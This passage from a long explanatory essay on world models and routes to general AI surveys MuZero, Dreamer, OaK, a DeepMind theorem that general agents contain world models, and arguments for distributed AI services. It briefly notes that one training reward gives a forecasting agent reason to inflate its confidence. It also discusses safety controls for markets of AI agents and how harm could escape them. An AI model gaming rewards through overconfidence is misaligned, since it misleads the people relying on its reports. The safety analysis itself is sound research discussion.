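- dynamics: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
- prediction: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

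The representation function h is the encoder. It produces the first latent state s⁰ from the observations so far, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game. The dynamics function g is the world model, which here also predicts the reward for each step. The prediction function f takes a latent state and outputs a policy p, which gives a probability for each action, and a value v, which estimates the reward still to come. The superscript k counts imagined steps, so s³ is the latent state after three imagined actions.

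To choose a real action, MuZero builds a tree of imagined futures, starting from s⁰. It runs many *simulations*, each of which adds one new state to the tree. Within the tree, a simulation picks the action with the highest score:

score = Q + P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this action) × c

Q is the average return from earlier simulations that took the action, P is the policy's probability for it, and c is close to 1.25. Suppose the search has run 16 simulations from a position with two possible moves. Move A has an average return of 0.6, a policy probability of 0.6 and 12 visits. Move B has an average return of 0.5, a policy probability of 0.4 and 4 visits. The scores are about 0.83 for A and 0.90 for B, so the search tries B next, even though A has the higher average return. The second term shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the search gradually concentrates on the moves with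 the best returns.

When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, g computes a new latent state and f estimates its value. MuZero adds this value to the predicted rewards along the path and uses the total to update the average for each action on the path. If an action's average was 4 after three visits and the new total is 6, its average becomes 4.5. After the last simulation, MuZero picks a real action with probabilities that depend on how often the search visited each one.

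MuZero searches entirely in latent states, so it never reconstructs an imagined board or screen. The environment supplies the legal moves for the current position, but the search has no access to the rules beyond that, so it could consider an illegal move a few steps ahead. The policy quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

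### Training on reward, value and policy

MuZero learns from games it has played. Training takes a stored stretch of play, encodes its first position, and feeds the actions that MuZero really took into the dynamics function for K = 5 steps. It then compares the predictions with what happened:

loss = Σ [ reward error + value error + policy error ] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the starting position and the five steps after it. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small, and its constant c is different from the one in the search. The reward target is the reward MuZero actually received. The value target in board games is the final result, and in Atari it is the reward over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the rest. The policy target is the search's visit counts, so the policy learns to predict which actions a search would visit most. A better policy makes the next search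 more efficient, and that search gives the policy a better target.

Training backpropagates the errors from every imagined step through all three networks, so it is end-to-end in a stronger sense than LeCun's design requires. The loss has no term for reconstructing the observation, and the latent state does not have to match the true state of the game.

### Value equivalence

Schrittwieser and colleagues call the idea behind this *value equivalence*. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if, starting from the same real state, a sequence of actions earns the same total reward in the model as in reality. Suppose the left corridor of a maze gives rewards of 0, 0 and 10, and the right corridor gives 1, 1 and 1. A model that predicts totals of 10 and 3 will lead a planner to the left corridor, even if it doesn't represent the walls, lighting or music. It can also represent two screens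 as the same state if they differ only in the position of a cloud.

This solves one of the problems LeCun raises, because a value-equivalent model doesn't need to predict details that don't affect the reward, such as the leaves on the trees in his driving example. Learning from reward also makes collapse less likely, since a network that gave every position the same features couldn't predict which positions win and which lose.

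However, the latent state now depends on the reward. If designers trained MuZero to finish a race and later wanted it to photograph clouds, its model might have discarded information about clouds. This is a problem for Silver and Sutton, whose agent's reward is supposed to change with the user's wishes. A model that learns only from reward also has little to learn from until rewards start to vary. If an agent has never reached the end of a long maze, all its rewards have been zero, and a model that always predicts zero fits them perfectly. MuZero's training also checks predictions only along the paths it played, and later tests found that its model is less reliable for other behavior.

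### How well MuZero played

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. It did slightly better at Go, while using less computation for each position in the search tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues also gave MuZero more time to search than it had in training. Training searches in Go took about 0.1 seconds, but even at 10 seconds per move, MuZero played about as well as a search that used the real rules.

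The Atari results matter more for AGI because the input is a screen and nobody supplies a simulator for planning. The table gives scores across 57 games, where 100% is a human tester's score.

| Agent | Learns a model? | Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | No | 37.5 billion | 1,920.6% | 4,024.9% |
| MuZero | Yes | 20 billion | 2,041.1% | 4,999.2% |
| LASER | No | 200 million | 431% | not given |
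| MuZero Reanalyze | Yes | 200 million | 731.1% | 2,168.9% |

MuZero beat R2D2, the best earlier system, on 42 of the 57 games. A version called MuZero Reanalyze runs new searches on old games as the network improves, so it can keep learning from them. This helped a great deal when experience was limited. But even 200 million frames is about 39 days of nonstop play at 60 frames a second, and 20 billion is more than ten years, so LeCun's complaint about how much practice reinforcement learning needs still applies.

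Searching before each move helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go. Atari scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations per move and then leveled off, probably because the model was less accurate than in Go. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, which means following the policy without looking ahead. By that point in training, the policy already provided most of the benefit of search.

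The search still mattered during training. On Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's objective with a standard model-free one and removed the search, while keeping the network size and amount of training the same. This version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. That is fairly good evidence that planning with a learned model can improve learning, although it comes from one game.

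MuZero is a general method more than a general agent, because it learned each game separately and what it learned about chess didn't help it play Pac-Man. Its dynamics function predicted a single next state for each action, which doesn't suit environments involving chance. The method also didn't directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) cites later versions for handling random environments, learning from less data and controlling video compression.

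### Dreamer practices in its own predictions

MuZero uses its world model to search before each action, whereas Dreamer uses its model to train a policy on imagined experience and then acts from that policy. Dreamer's approach is closer to Sutton's Dyna. The first version of Dreamer, in 2019, controlled simulated bodies, and the second, in 2020, played Atari games.

These versions and the third learn a recurrent latent model, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step, the model predicts the new latent state from this memory and the last action. The encoder then computes a latent state from the real image, and training reduces the difference between the two states. A decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state, and another part of the network predicts the reward. The reconstruction error stops the encoder from discarding whatever is hard to predict, and it lets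 the model learn before the agent has found any reward.

Dreamer then starts from latent states it encountered in real play and lets the policy choose actions while the model predicts what follows. This stage needs no images. The critic learns to estimate future reward in these rollouts, and the policy learns to favor actions that lead to higher estimates. The agent then acts in the real environment, adds the new experience to its memory, and improves the model again.

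*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, whose main advantage was that one set of default settings worked across many kinds of task. The researchers used the same settings for Minecraft, a video game in which every world is different and a player has to make a series of tools before mining a diamond. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch, without human recordings or a hand-designed sequence of lessons. Every DreamerV3 agent they trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, while the strongest competing algorithms got as far as advanced items such as the iron pickaxe. Minecraft runs at 20 steps a second, so 100 million steps is about 58 days of play. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, although they already know what to do.

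The same researchers tested which training signal mattered most by stopping either the reward and value errors or the reconstruction error from shaping the latent state. They found that Dreamer relies mainly on reconstruction. This counts against the strongest reading of "reward is enough", in which the agent should learn to perceive from reward alone. It supports LeCun's view that most learning should come from observation, although Dreamer does this by reconstructing pixels, which he wants to avoid. MuZero's success without reconstruction shows that an agent can do without it, at least when rewards are frequent or games take little compute to simulate.

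### Dreamer 4 and learning from recordings

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 in three phases on recordings of Minecraft, without letting it play the game. Their eventual aim is to train robots for which trial and error would be unsafe or slow.

In the first phase, a network called a tokenizer learns to compress video frames by reconstructing them when up to 90% of each image is missing. The researchers then freeze the tokenizer and train a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. Only a small share of the videos need to include the player's actions, because the model can learn how the game looks and changes from the rest. This gives some support to LeCun's idea of learning from video.

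In the second phase, the transformer also learns to predict actions and rewards for a chosen task, which gives the agent a policy that imitates the recorded players. The policy uses the world model's features, but the world model has no access to the task. Otherwise, the world model might learn to predict that a player whose task is to get wood will soon have it, regardless of the player's actions.

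In the third phase, the policy improves through reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts, which the world model generates from starting points in the recordings. A penalty keeps the policy fairly close to the imitation policy, which limits how far it can move into situations the model wasn't trained on. The transformer stays frozen during this phase. Training all of it brought small additional benefits but took more computation, so in this case most of the gain from reinforcement learning didn't depend on adjusting the model and the policy together.

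Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft by learning only from recordings. Obtaining a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, which the agent chooses based on raw images. Dreamer 4 clearly outperformed VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that learned from recorded play, while using 100 times less data. It usually makes the early tools, but its success rate drops sharply at the iron pickaxe, and most attempts end without a diamond.

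Looking that far ahead is difficult even with an accurate model. Dreamer 4 multiplies the value of a future reward by 0.997 for every step until it arrives, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of its value, and one 20,000 steps away counts for practically nothing. So it's not surprising that the agent learns a set of tasks instead of a single long one. These agents need rewards along the way, even though a single distant reward may be enough in principle.

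Learning from recordings is also in tension with the claim that a fixed dataset can only solve problems that someone has largely solved already. Dreamer 4 improved on the behavior in its data by practicing in its model. But it learned what counts as a reward from recorded examples, so it couldn't have learned to value something that never appeared in them. It can discover better ways to get a diamond, but that is still far from the squirrel's nut harvester.

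| | MuZero | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What shapes the latent state | Reward, value and policy errors | Mainly reconstruction | Reconstruction in the tokenizer, then prediction, reward and imitation in the transformer |
| How it uses the model | Searches before each action | Practices in imagination | Practices in imagination |
| Where its experience comes from | Its own play | Its own play | Recorded play |
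| Does the model keep learning while the policy improves? | Yes | Yes | No |

### OaK and the big world hypothesis

Sutton would object to the last entry in the table. He thinks an agent should never stop learning, because of what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the *big world hypothesis*. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarizes the hypothesis as the claim that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's model can therefore only approximate the world, and an approximation that is good for one place or time will be poor for another. A delivery robot can't store every street in every city, but it can keep learning the streets where it currently works.

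The premise is hard to deny, since the world contains the agent and all the other agents, but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion. If the parts of the world that matter for a task change slowly, a fixed model may be good enough for years, and an agent can handle some changes by keeping notes instead of adjusting its weights. How much the hypothesis matters in practice depends on how often the agent's situation changes in ways its existing model can't cover.

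Sutton's design for such an agent is OaK (Options and Knowledge). In *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*, a report on the Chinese site IT168, 钟 (2026) describes OaK as an agent that keeps learning a world model while it runs and uses the model to predict the long-term results of its behavior. An *option* is an action that extends over time, such as walking to the door, and consists of a policy and a rule for when to stop.

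In a 2025 lecture, Sutton described how the agent would develop its own options. It first constructs features of its experience that seem useful, such as being near a door. It then sets itself the subtask of bringing about one of these features and learns an option that does so. Next it learns a model of the option, which predicts where the option will end and how much reward the agent will collect on the way. Finally, it plans with these models and uses what it learns to help decide which features to construct next.

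OaK's options address a weakness in H-JEPA, whose subgoals come at fixed intervals. An option ends when its stopping condition is met, so "wait for the train" can be one step in a plan whether the train takes two minutes or twenty. OaK also offers an answer to the question LeCun left open about the configurator, because the agent sets its own subtasks. But features that are easy to construct may make useless subtasks, and an agent could generate a huge number of them. Sutton proposes keeping the features that help with planning and discarding the rest. OaK is still a proposed design, with no results comparable to MuZero's or Dreamer's.

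The design also needs networks that can keep learning indefinitely. Current ones tend to forget old skills, and some gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton considers the forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he helped develop.

### Two companies betting on experience

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026 to work on these ideas. Sutton says current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need fundamentally new ideas (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). The company hopes to one day build a trillion-parameter agent that can keep learning and planning as events unfold while using only 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*).

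The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture* also reports that Oak Lab wants algorithms that learn without storing or replaying data. This would be a big change from the systems that have worked so far. MuZero kept its most recent million board games in memory, and its more data-efficient version relied on revisiting old ones. An agent that uses each experience only once has to learn much more from it.

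Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has far more money. It has raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion from investors including Nvidia, Google and a British state fund, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)*. Silver calls the planned system a "superlearner" and says that success would be a breakthrough comparable to Darwin's. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that the company registered in London in November 2025 and that Silver wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence". Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, reports that the company will train the system on Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors.

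*Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the company planned to use the methods that had worked for DeepMind's game-playing systems. The six recruits include Junhyuk Oh, whose 2017 value prediction network Schrittwieser and colleagues considered perhaps the closest forerunner of MuZero, so the team has experience with learned models and planning. But the coverage of both companies describes aims, people, money and hardware, and no experiments. Much of the experimental support for the approach comes from MuZero and Dreamer 4, which are older than either company.

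## Letting one large network learn its world model implicitly

LeCun's architecture, MuZero and Dreamer all contain a network dedicated to predicting the next state. Many researchers think designers can leave this network out. They argue that if a large network learns to predict and act well in enough situations, it will learn how the world works in the process, and that knowledge will be stored in the same weights that choose the actions.

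In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks took the more extreme position that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behavior can come from perceiving and acting without any internal representation of it. DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, seemed to support him. This single network used the same weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It learned mostly by imitating recorded behavior and had no component for predicting the next state. But its range of skills doesn't show whether it understood those environments or had memorized good responses to common situations.

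Few defenders of large networks now share Brooks's view that an agent can do without a model. Evidence is growing that such networks learn models by themselves. For example, a network trained only on lists of Othello moves learned to track the board. A network trained on thousands of tasks can't memorize an answer for every situation, but facts about how objects move help with most tasks, so training should favor learning those facts. Designers also don't have to decide what information the world model should keep, a decision that went wrong in H-JEPA when its encoder kept the room but lost the robot's arm.

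### What a general agent has to know

The most rigorous argument for this view is a theorem from Google DeepMind. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, whatever its architecture or training.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that the agent always sees the current state. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probability of each next state, P(s′ | s, a), depends only on the current state and action and never changes.

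A simple goal is to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually, perhaps while taking a certain action. Goals can form sequences, and the number of subgoals in a sequence is its depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it only has to satisfy a limit on its *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

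P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues recover the transition probabilities by offering the agent choices between two goals. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. The observer asks the robot to make the door open either at most r times or more than r times over its next ten pushes. The robot has to commit to one goal with its first action.

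If the door opens 30% of the time, the chance of more than two openings in ten pushes is 62%, and the chance of more than three is 35%. An optimal robot therefore switches from choosing "more than r openings" to choosing "at most r openings" when r rises from 2 to 3. An observer who sees this switch can infer that the door opens between about 26% and 36% of the time, without watching any pushes. Using more pushes narrows the range, and repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces a complete world model.

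An imperfect robot may switch slightly too early or too late, so the estimate P̂ has an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the sticky door, with δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07. Reducing this bound to 0.007 takes goals about 100 times as deep. An agent with δ = 0.9 only has to succeed a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but the bound for it is also 0.07 at a depth of 901. So even an unreliable agent must know its environment well if its limited success extends to very deep goals.

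The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. If a robot's only goal is for the door to be open at the next step, it needs to know that pushing works better than knocking, but not by how much. It would push whether the success rates were 90% for pushing and 10% for knocking, or 31% and 30%. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover useful limits on the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices.

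They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents did well on average but failed completely at some goals, which violated the regret condition. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't require its assumptions to hold exactly, although the test environment was tiny.

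### What the theorem leaves open

An agent can satisfy the theorem's conditions and still be wrong about rare events. Suppose a wheel slips once in 1,000 turns. With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. The agent could treat a slip as impossible and still meet the regret condition, which is dangerous if the wheel slips at the top of a staircase.

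The theorem's method infers the world model from the agent's choices, so it works without access to the weights but doesn't show where the network stores that knowledge. It also needs an agent that will accept thousands of precisely worded goals. The method recovers how the environment actually behaves, which may differ from what the agent believes. An agent that knows a great deal but plans poorly could look ignorant.

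The theorem also doesn't show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they proved the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it for anything in particular. The agent might compare imagined futures, or training might have turned that knowledge into habits. The guarantee covers new goals in the same environment, but not changes to the environment. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt found that adapting to enough changes requires knowledge of causes, which can't always be inferred from transition probabilities.

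Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state, and showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough, each a choice between two alternatives. The extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds because its goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it has done so. If the goals refer to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent may not need to know how the world works. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, its best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent also had to finish quickly.

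Richens and colleagues conclude that their theorem favors explicit world models, because if an agent has to learn a model anyway, designers might as well train one directly and use it for planning. A defender of the implicit approach can reply that a general network already has the knowledge, so a separate component would duplicate it. The theorem doesn't settle this, because it applies to agents that are already general and doesn't show which kind of training produces them sooner. Good performance on a narrower task guarantees much less about a network's world model. For example, a network can give good taxi directions even when its implied street map is incoherent.

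### Agents that write out their predictions

A language model already produces text about what will happen next, so one way to bring out its implicit world model is to have it write a forecast before each action. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 2 billion parameters to do this. The same network writes a short forecast, estimates its chance of success, reasons about the task and then acts, whereas some web agents consult a separate simulator for the forecast.

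Zhang and colleagues first tried fine-tuning the model on examples of looking ahead and then applying reinforcement learning. The model learned to write plausible forecasts, but they were often poorly grounded or misleading. The researchers call this the *format-capability gap*. They concluded that late-stage training can bring out an ability the model already has but does not easily add a new one.

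Their solution starts earlier. They took a large collection of recorded agent runs and inserted summaries of what happened next, with an estimated chance of success supplied by another language model. The agent learned to write each summary from only the earlier part of the run, so it had to predict. A second stage taught it a fixed format for its forecasts. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded it for completing tasks, for naming milestones that later appeared in the run, and for giving accurate estimates of success. The reward for accuracy was

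I − (q − I)²

where q is the agent's stated chance of success and I is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that gives itself an 80% chance earns 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails.

On search and mathematics tasks, this method did better than other ways of training the same model. However, the experiment tested only one small model, and the rewards have weaknesses. An agent can score well on milestones by predicting things that are almost certain to happen. Its stated confidence also counts toward the reward for its actions, which gives it a reason to be overconfident. The researchers expect the accuracy reward to limit this overconfidence.

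The experiment supports combining the predictor and the policy in one network. However, the first attempt failed, and the approach worked only after the researchers explicitly trained the network to predict. This counts against the more optimistic view that a useful world model will appear without training aimed at it.

### Predicting video and actions together

LeCun objects that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, since nobody needs to write down what everyone learned as a baby. In *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model reads in training. Much of that visual data is irrelevant detail, so the ratio exaggerates the gap. The objection is also much weaker against a network that learns from video as well as text.

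A *world action model* is a network that learns to predict both the coming video and the robot's actions. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) contrasts this joint design with an older, cascaded one, in which a video generator predicts the coming video and another model infers which movements would turn each frame into the next. If the generator draws a cup slightly too far left, the hand reaches too far left, and the failed grasp doesn't improve the generator. In a joint design, training on errors in the actions can also correct what the network has learned about the scene.

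The robot model in *SWAM* (2026) starts as a pretrained video model that already connects descriptions with movement. Training then continues end to end on recordings that include actions, while the model keeps learning to predict video. Other joint models start with random noise and gradually turn it into both a video and a sequence of actions. If the video and actions have separate noise levels, the network can also train on video without recorded actions, so it depends less than LeWorldModel on having a recorded action at every step.

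These systems use their predictions very differently once they control a robot. *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) reports that DreamZero and LingBot-VA keep generating video while they act, whereas Fast-WAM predicts video only during training and then outputs only actions. According to *Physical AI* (2026), Cosmos Policy predicts the outcomes and values of several candidate actions and uses them to choose. Cosmos Policy thus plans with the same network that proposes the actions. Fast-WAM is closer to a purely implicit world model, because after training, what it learned from predicting video affects only its choice of actions. But *Physical AI* notes that real-world evidence that this works is still limited.

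*ZimaBlue* (2026) credits DreamZero with showing that knowledge from video can help a robot generalize to new tasks and bodies. Some evidence also suggests that learning to act improves prediction. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) compared two models with the same architecture, both trained to predict video from given actions. The one that also learned to choose actions predicted better. The researchers' explanation is that choosing an action requires knowing where the robot is relative to the objects around it. This fits the H-JEPA result on DROID, where the encoder stopped losing information about the robot's arm once it had to infer the robot's actions. However, some standard video scores measure only how realistic a video looks, and a realistic video can still show the wrong result of an action.

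Sharing a network also has drawbacks. The network has to generate both detailed images and precise movements, and *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) warns that what improves one may not improve the other. *ZimaBlue* criticizes many joint models for predicting video and actions over the same short period, although a robot may need to correct its grip immediately and predict the state of the room much further ahead. Researchers also haven't settled on the best order for generating video and actions. *OpenWAM* (2026) provides a way to compare generating video first, actions first, both together or each separately, while keeping the underlying video model the same.

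World action models show that a robot doesn't need a separate world-model component, but even Fast-WAM is trained in world prediction, so this training may still be necessary.

### Whether errors compound

LeCun also argues that language models can't be reliable over long outputs because of how they generate text. They produce one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. If every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

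P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With a 1% error rate per token, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has a 0.004% chance. In his 2024 slides, LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still presenting the formula in September 2025. His redesign would search for a good answer in latent space before turning it into words, and spend more time on harder questions.

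The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), LeCun acknowledged that independence was "a very strong assumption" but maintained that errors accumulate exponentially. Generating one token at a time doesn't by itself limit what a model can express. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) explains that the probability of any complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the earlier ones, so a perfect next-token predictor could produce perfect plans. Real predictors, however, make small mistakes.

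Those mistakes aren't equally likely everywhere. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose splitting the n tokens into k important ones, such as factual claims and logical steps, and the rest, which are much easier to get right:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Arbuzov and colleagues cite research that puts the share of important tokens at about 9%. If 90 tokens in 1,000 have an error rate of 1% and the others are almost always right, the answer has a 40% chance of being correct, compared with 0.004% under LeCun's formula. But if the share stays at 9%, the chance falls to about 0.01% at 10,000 tokens, so having fewer important tokens only delays the decline. They expect the number of important decisions to grow more slowly than the length of the answer. That is plausible for an essay about one idea, but they haven't fitted their model to any single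 benchmark.

Dependence between errors can also lower accuracy. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models were more accurate on the last digit of an answer when the earlier digits were correct. This means that errors aren't independent, and that an early mistake makes later ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) approximates the error rate at step t as q̄(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q̄ is the error rate when everything so far is correct and c is the influence of earlier errors. If q̄ is 1% and c is 0.05, the error rate reaches about 11% by step 50. These values are illustrative, since the paper doesn't estimate q̄ or c from data.

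LeCun's argument depends mainly on whether a model can recover from its errors. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a decline in quality with length by assuming that later tokens never correct an error. A model that recalculates a wrong sum breaks that assumption. Suppose an agent goes wrong on 1% of its steps but has a 20% chance of getting back on track at each step after that. Over any long run, it will be on track about 95% of the time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, makes the same point about systems that check their own work. LeCun's algebra is correct, but it may not describe the systems people actually run.

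By 2026, LeCun's formula clearly didn't fit the best language models. Coding agents built on them worked for hours, writing programs, running tests and fixing what failed. A session like that can easily run to 100,000 tokens, and even with only one fatal error per 10,000 tokens, the formula would give it a 0.005% chance of success. In September, GPT-6 Astra also scored 62.7% on the unfamiliar interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 under the standard test conditions. Either fatal errors had become extremely rare or the agents were recovering from most of their mistakes. The way they test and fix their work suggests that recovery explains much of their success.

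LeCun could fairly point out that tests, tools and repeated attempts go beyond plain next-token prediction. In 2024, he predicted that systems that plan their answers would arrive soon and look extremely different from existing language models. The systems that followed mostly still generated one token at a time, but added long written reasoning and checks.

Errors can also build up over a rollout in his own design. The hospital robot corrects for them by looking again after each action, much as a coding agent does by running a test. Neither can recover this way from an action it can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

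## The case for separate systems and for world models without an agent

LeCun, Sutton and the defenders of large networks all want to build a general agent, though they disagree about how it should get its world model. Some other researchers don't want to build such an agent. Eric Drexler and others expect general capability to come from many limited systems that work together. Yoshua Bengio wants a powerful world model with no goals of its own, and David Dalrymple wants one that people can check before any AI system relies on it.

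### General intelligence as a set of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described general intelligence as *comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS. Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought researchers had been too quick to picture advanced AI as a mind. Sotala (2020) defines a service as an AI system that does a limited task with limited time and resources. One of Drexler's examples is language translation. A translation service could draw on superhuman knowledge of chemistry, philosophy and history, but it would still only turn one text into another.

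In this model, generality comes from automating AI development. Drexler reasons that if AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate the tasks of AI researchers, such as designing networks and testing the results. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, Drexler (2019) writes, "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI," meaning that a comprehensive set of services provides the generality. For example, when a hospital needs software to read a new kind of scan, some services would build it and others would test it, and no single service would need to do everything.

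Drexler also separates building a system from using it. Sutton's OaK would keep learning while in use, so it could change after its developers had tested it. A service stays the same until its developers release a new version, which they can test first. They can also train a service on far more experience than one machine could collect, for example by pooling millions of miles of driving a day from a fleet of cars.

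Because services exchange explicit inputs and outputs, engineers don't need to understand the networks inside a service to replace it, compare it with an alternative, or have a second service criticize its plans. Drexler expects those networks to stay opaque, but engineers can control what information a service receives, which limits what it can reveal. For example, a scheduling service that never receives patients' diagnoses can't leak them, except for any it guesses from the appointments.

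Drexler's economic argument is that unused abilities cost money. He predicted that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. AI development has mostly gone the other way. Gato was an early example, and people now use the same language models to translate, write software and plan trips. Training on a wide range of material turned out to help with individual tasks, and a general model can spread its training cost over many uses. Companies often limit a general model to one bounded job, but its other abilities remain in the weights.

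Drexler also argues that AGI agents would offer no compelling value beyond what services provide. That may be true for society, but an investor might well prefer an agent that can run a business unsupervised over services that someone has to direct.

### A patchwork of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest that composite AGI might arise without anyone designing it. They think safety research has neglected this possibility. Under their *patchwork AGI hypothesis*, general intelligence first appears in a network of agents that are not individually general. In their example, several agents produce a financial report. One finds news and company filings, another extracts the revenue figures, a third runs code to analyze trends, and a coordinating agent assigns the work and writes the summary.

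Their economic argument is that a frontier model costs more than most tasks justify, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if frontier models became much cheaper, a specialized model might still cost slightly less. Each task can go to whichever agent does it best, and shared protocols let agents find and call one another. But if connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and a patchwork AGI will take longer to emerge.

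The case for separate systems also rested partly on the limits of single agents. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could complete only software tasks that take people less than three hours. By May 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that limit at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The more of a job one agent can do alone, the less reason there is to use several, though specialists could still be cheaper.

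A patchwork AGI would be hard to recognize. Developers can test a single system before releasing it, but perhaps nobody is testing what a whole network of agents can do, and a better agent for coordinating the others could suddenly make the network more capable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone.

They would also have agents trade services inside a controlled market. Each agent would have to pass safety checks before joining, carry an identity tied to a legal owner, and stay within a registered role. For risky tasks it might have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity looked dangerous.

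Tomašev and colleagues think a market of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can see transactions between agents more easily than reasoning inside a network. But a market sealed off from the outside world would have little economic value, and every connection to that world is a way for harm to get out. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that let an agent charge more, which would work only if buyers valued the certificates or were obliged to ask for them.

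### The average trap

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that systems of specialized agents are necessary for AGI. Their first argument is that a single model has to compromise between tasks. Compared with a set of specialists, its average loss is higher by about

Σ (αₖ / 2) × ‖θ_mono − θₖ*‖²

Here αₖ is the share of task k in the training data, θ_mono is the single model's weights, and θₖ* is the weights that would be best for task k alone. The distance between θ_mono and θₖ* counts more when small changes in the weights reduce performance on task k more.

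Suppose a model has only one weight, and its loss on each of two equally common tasks is the squared distance from that task's best weight. If the best weights are 0 and 10, the best compromise is 5, which gives a loss of 25 on both tasks. A separate model for each task would have no loss. Liao and colleagues call this the *average trap*.

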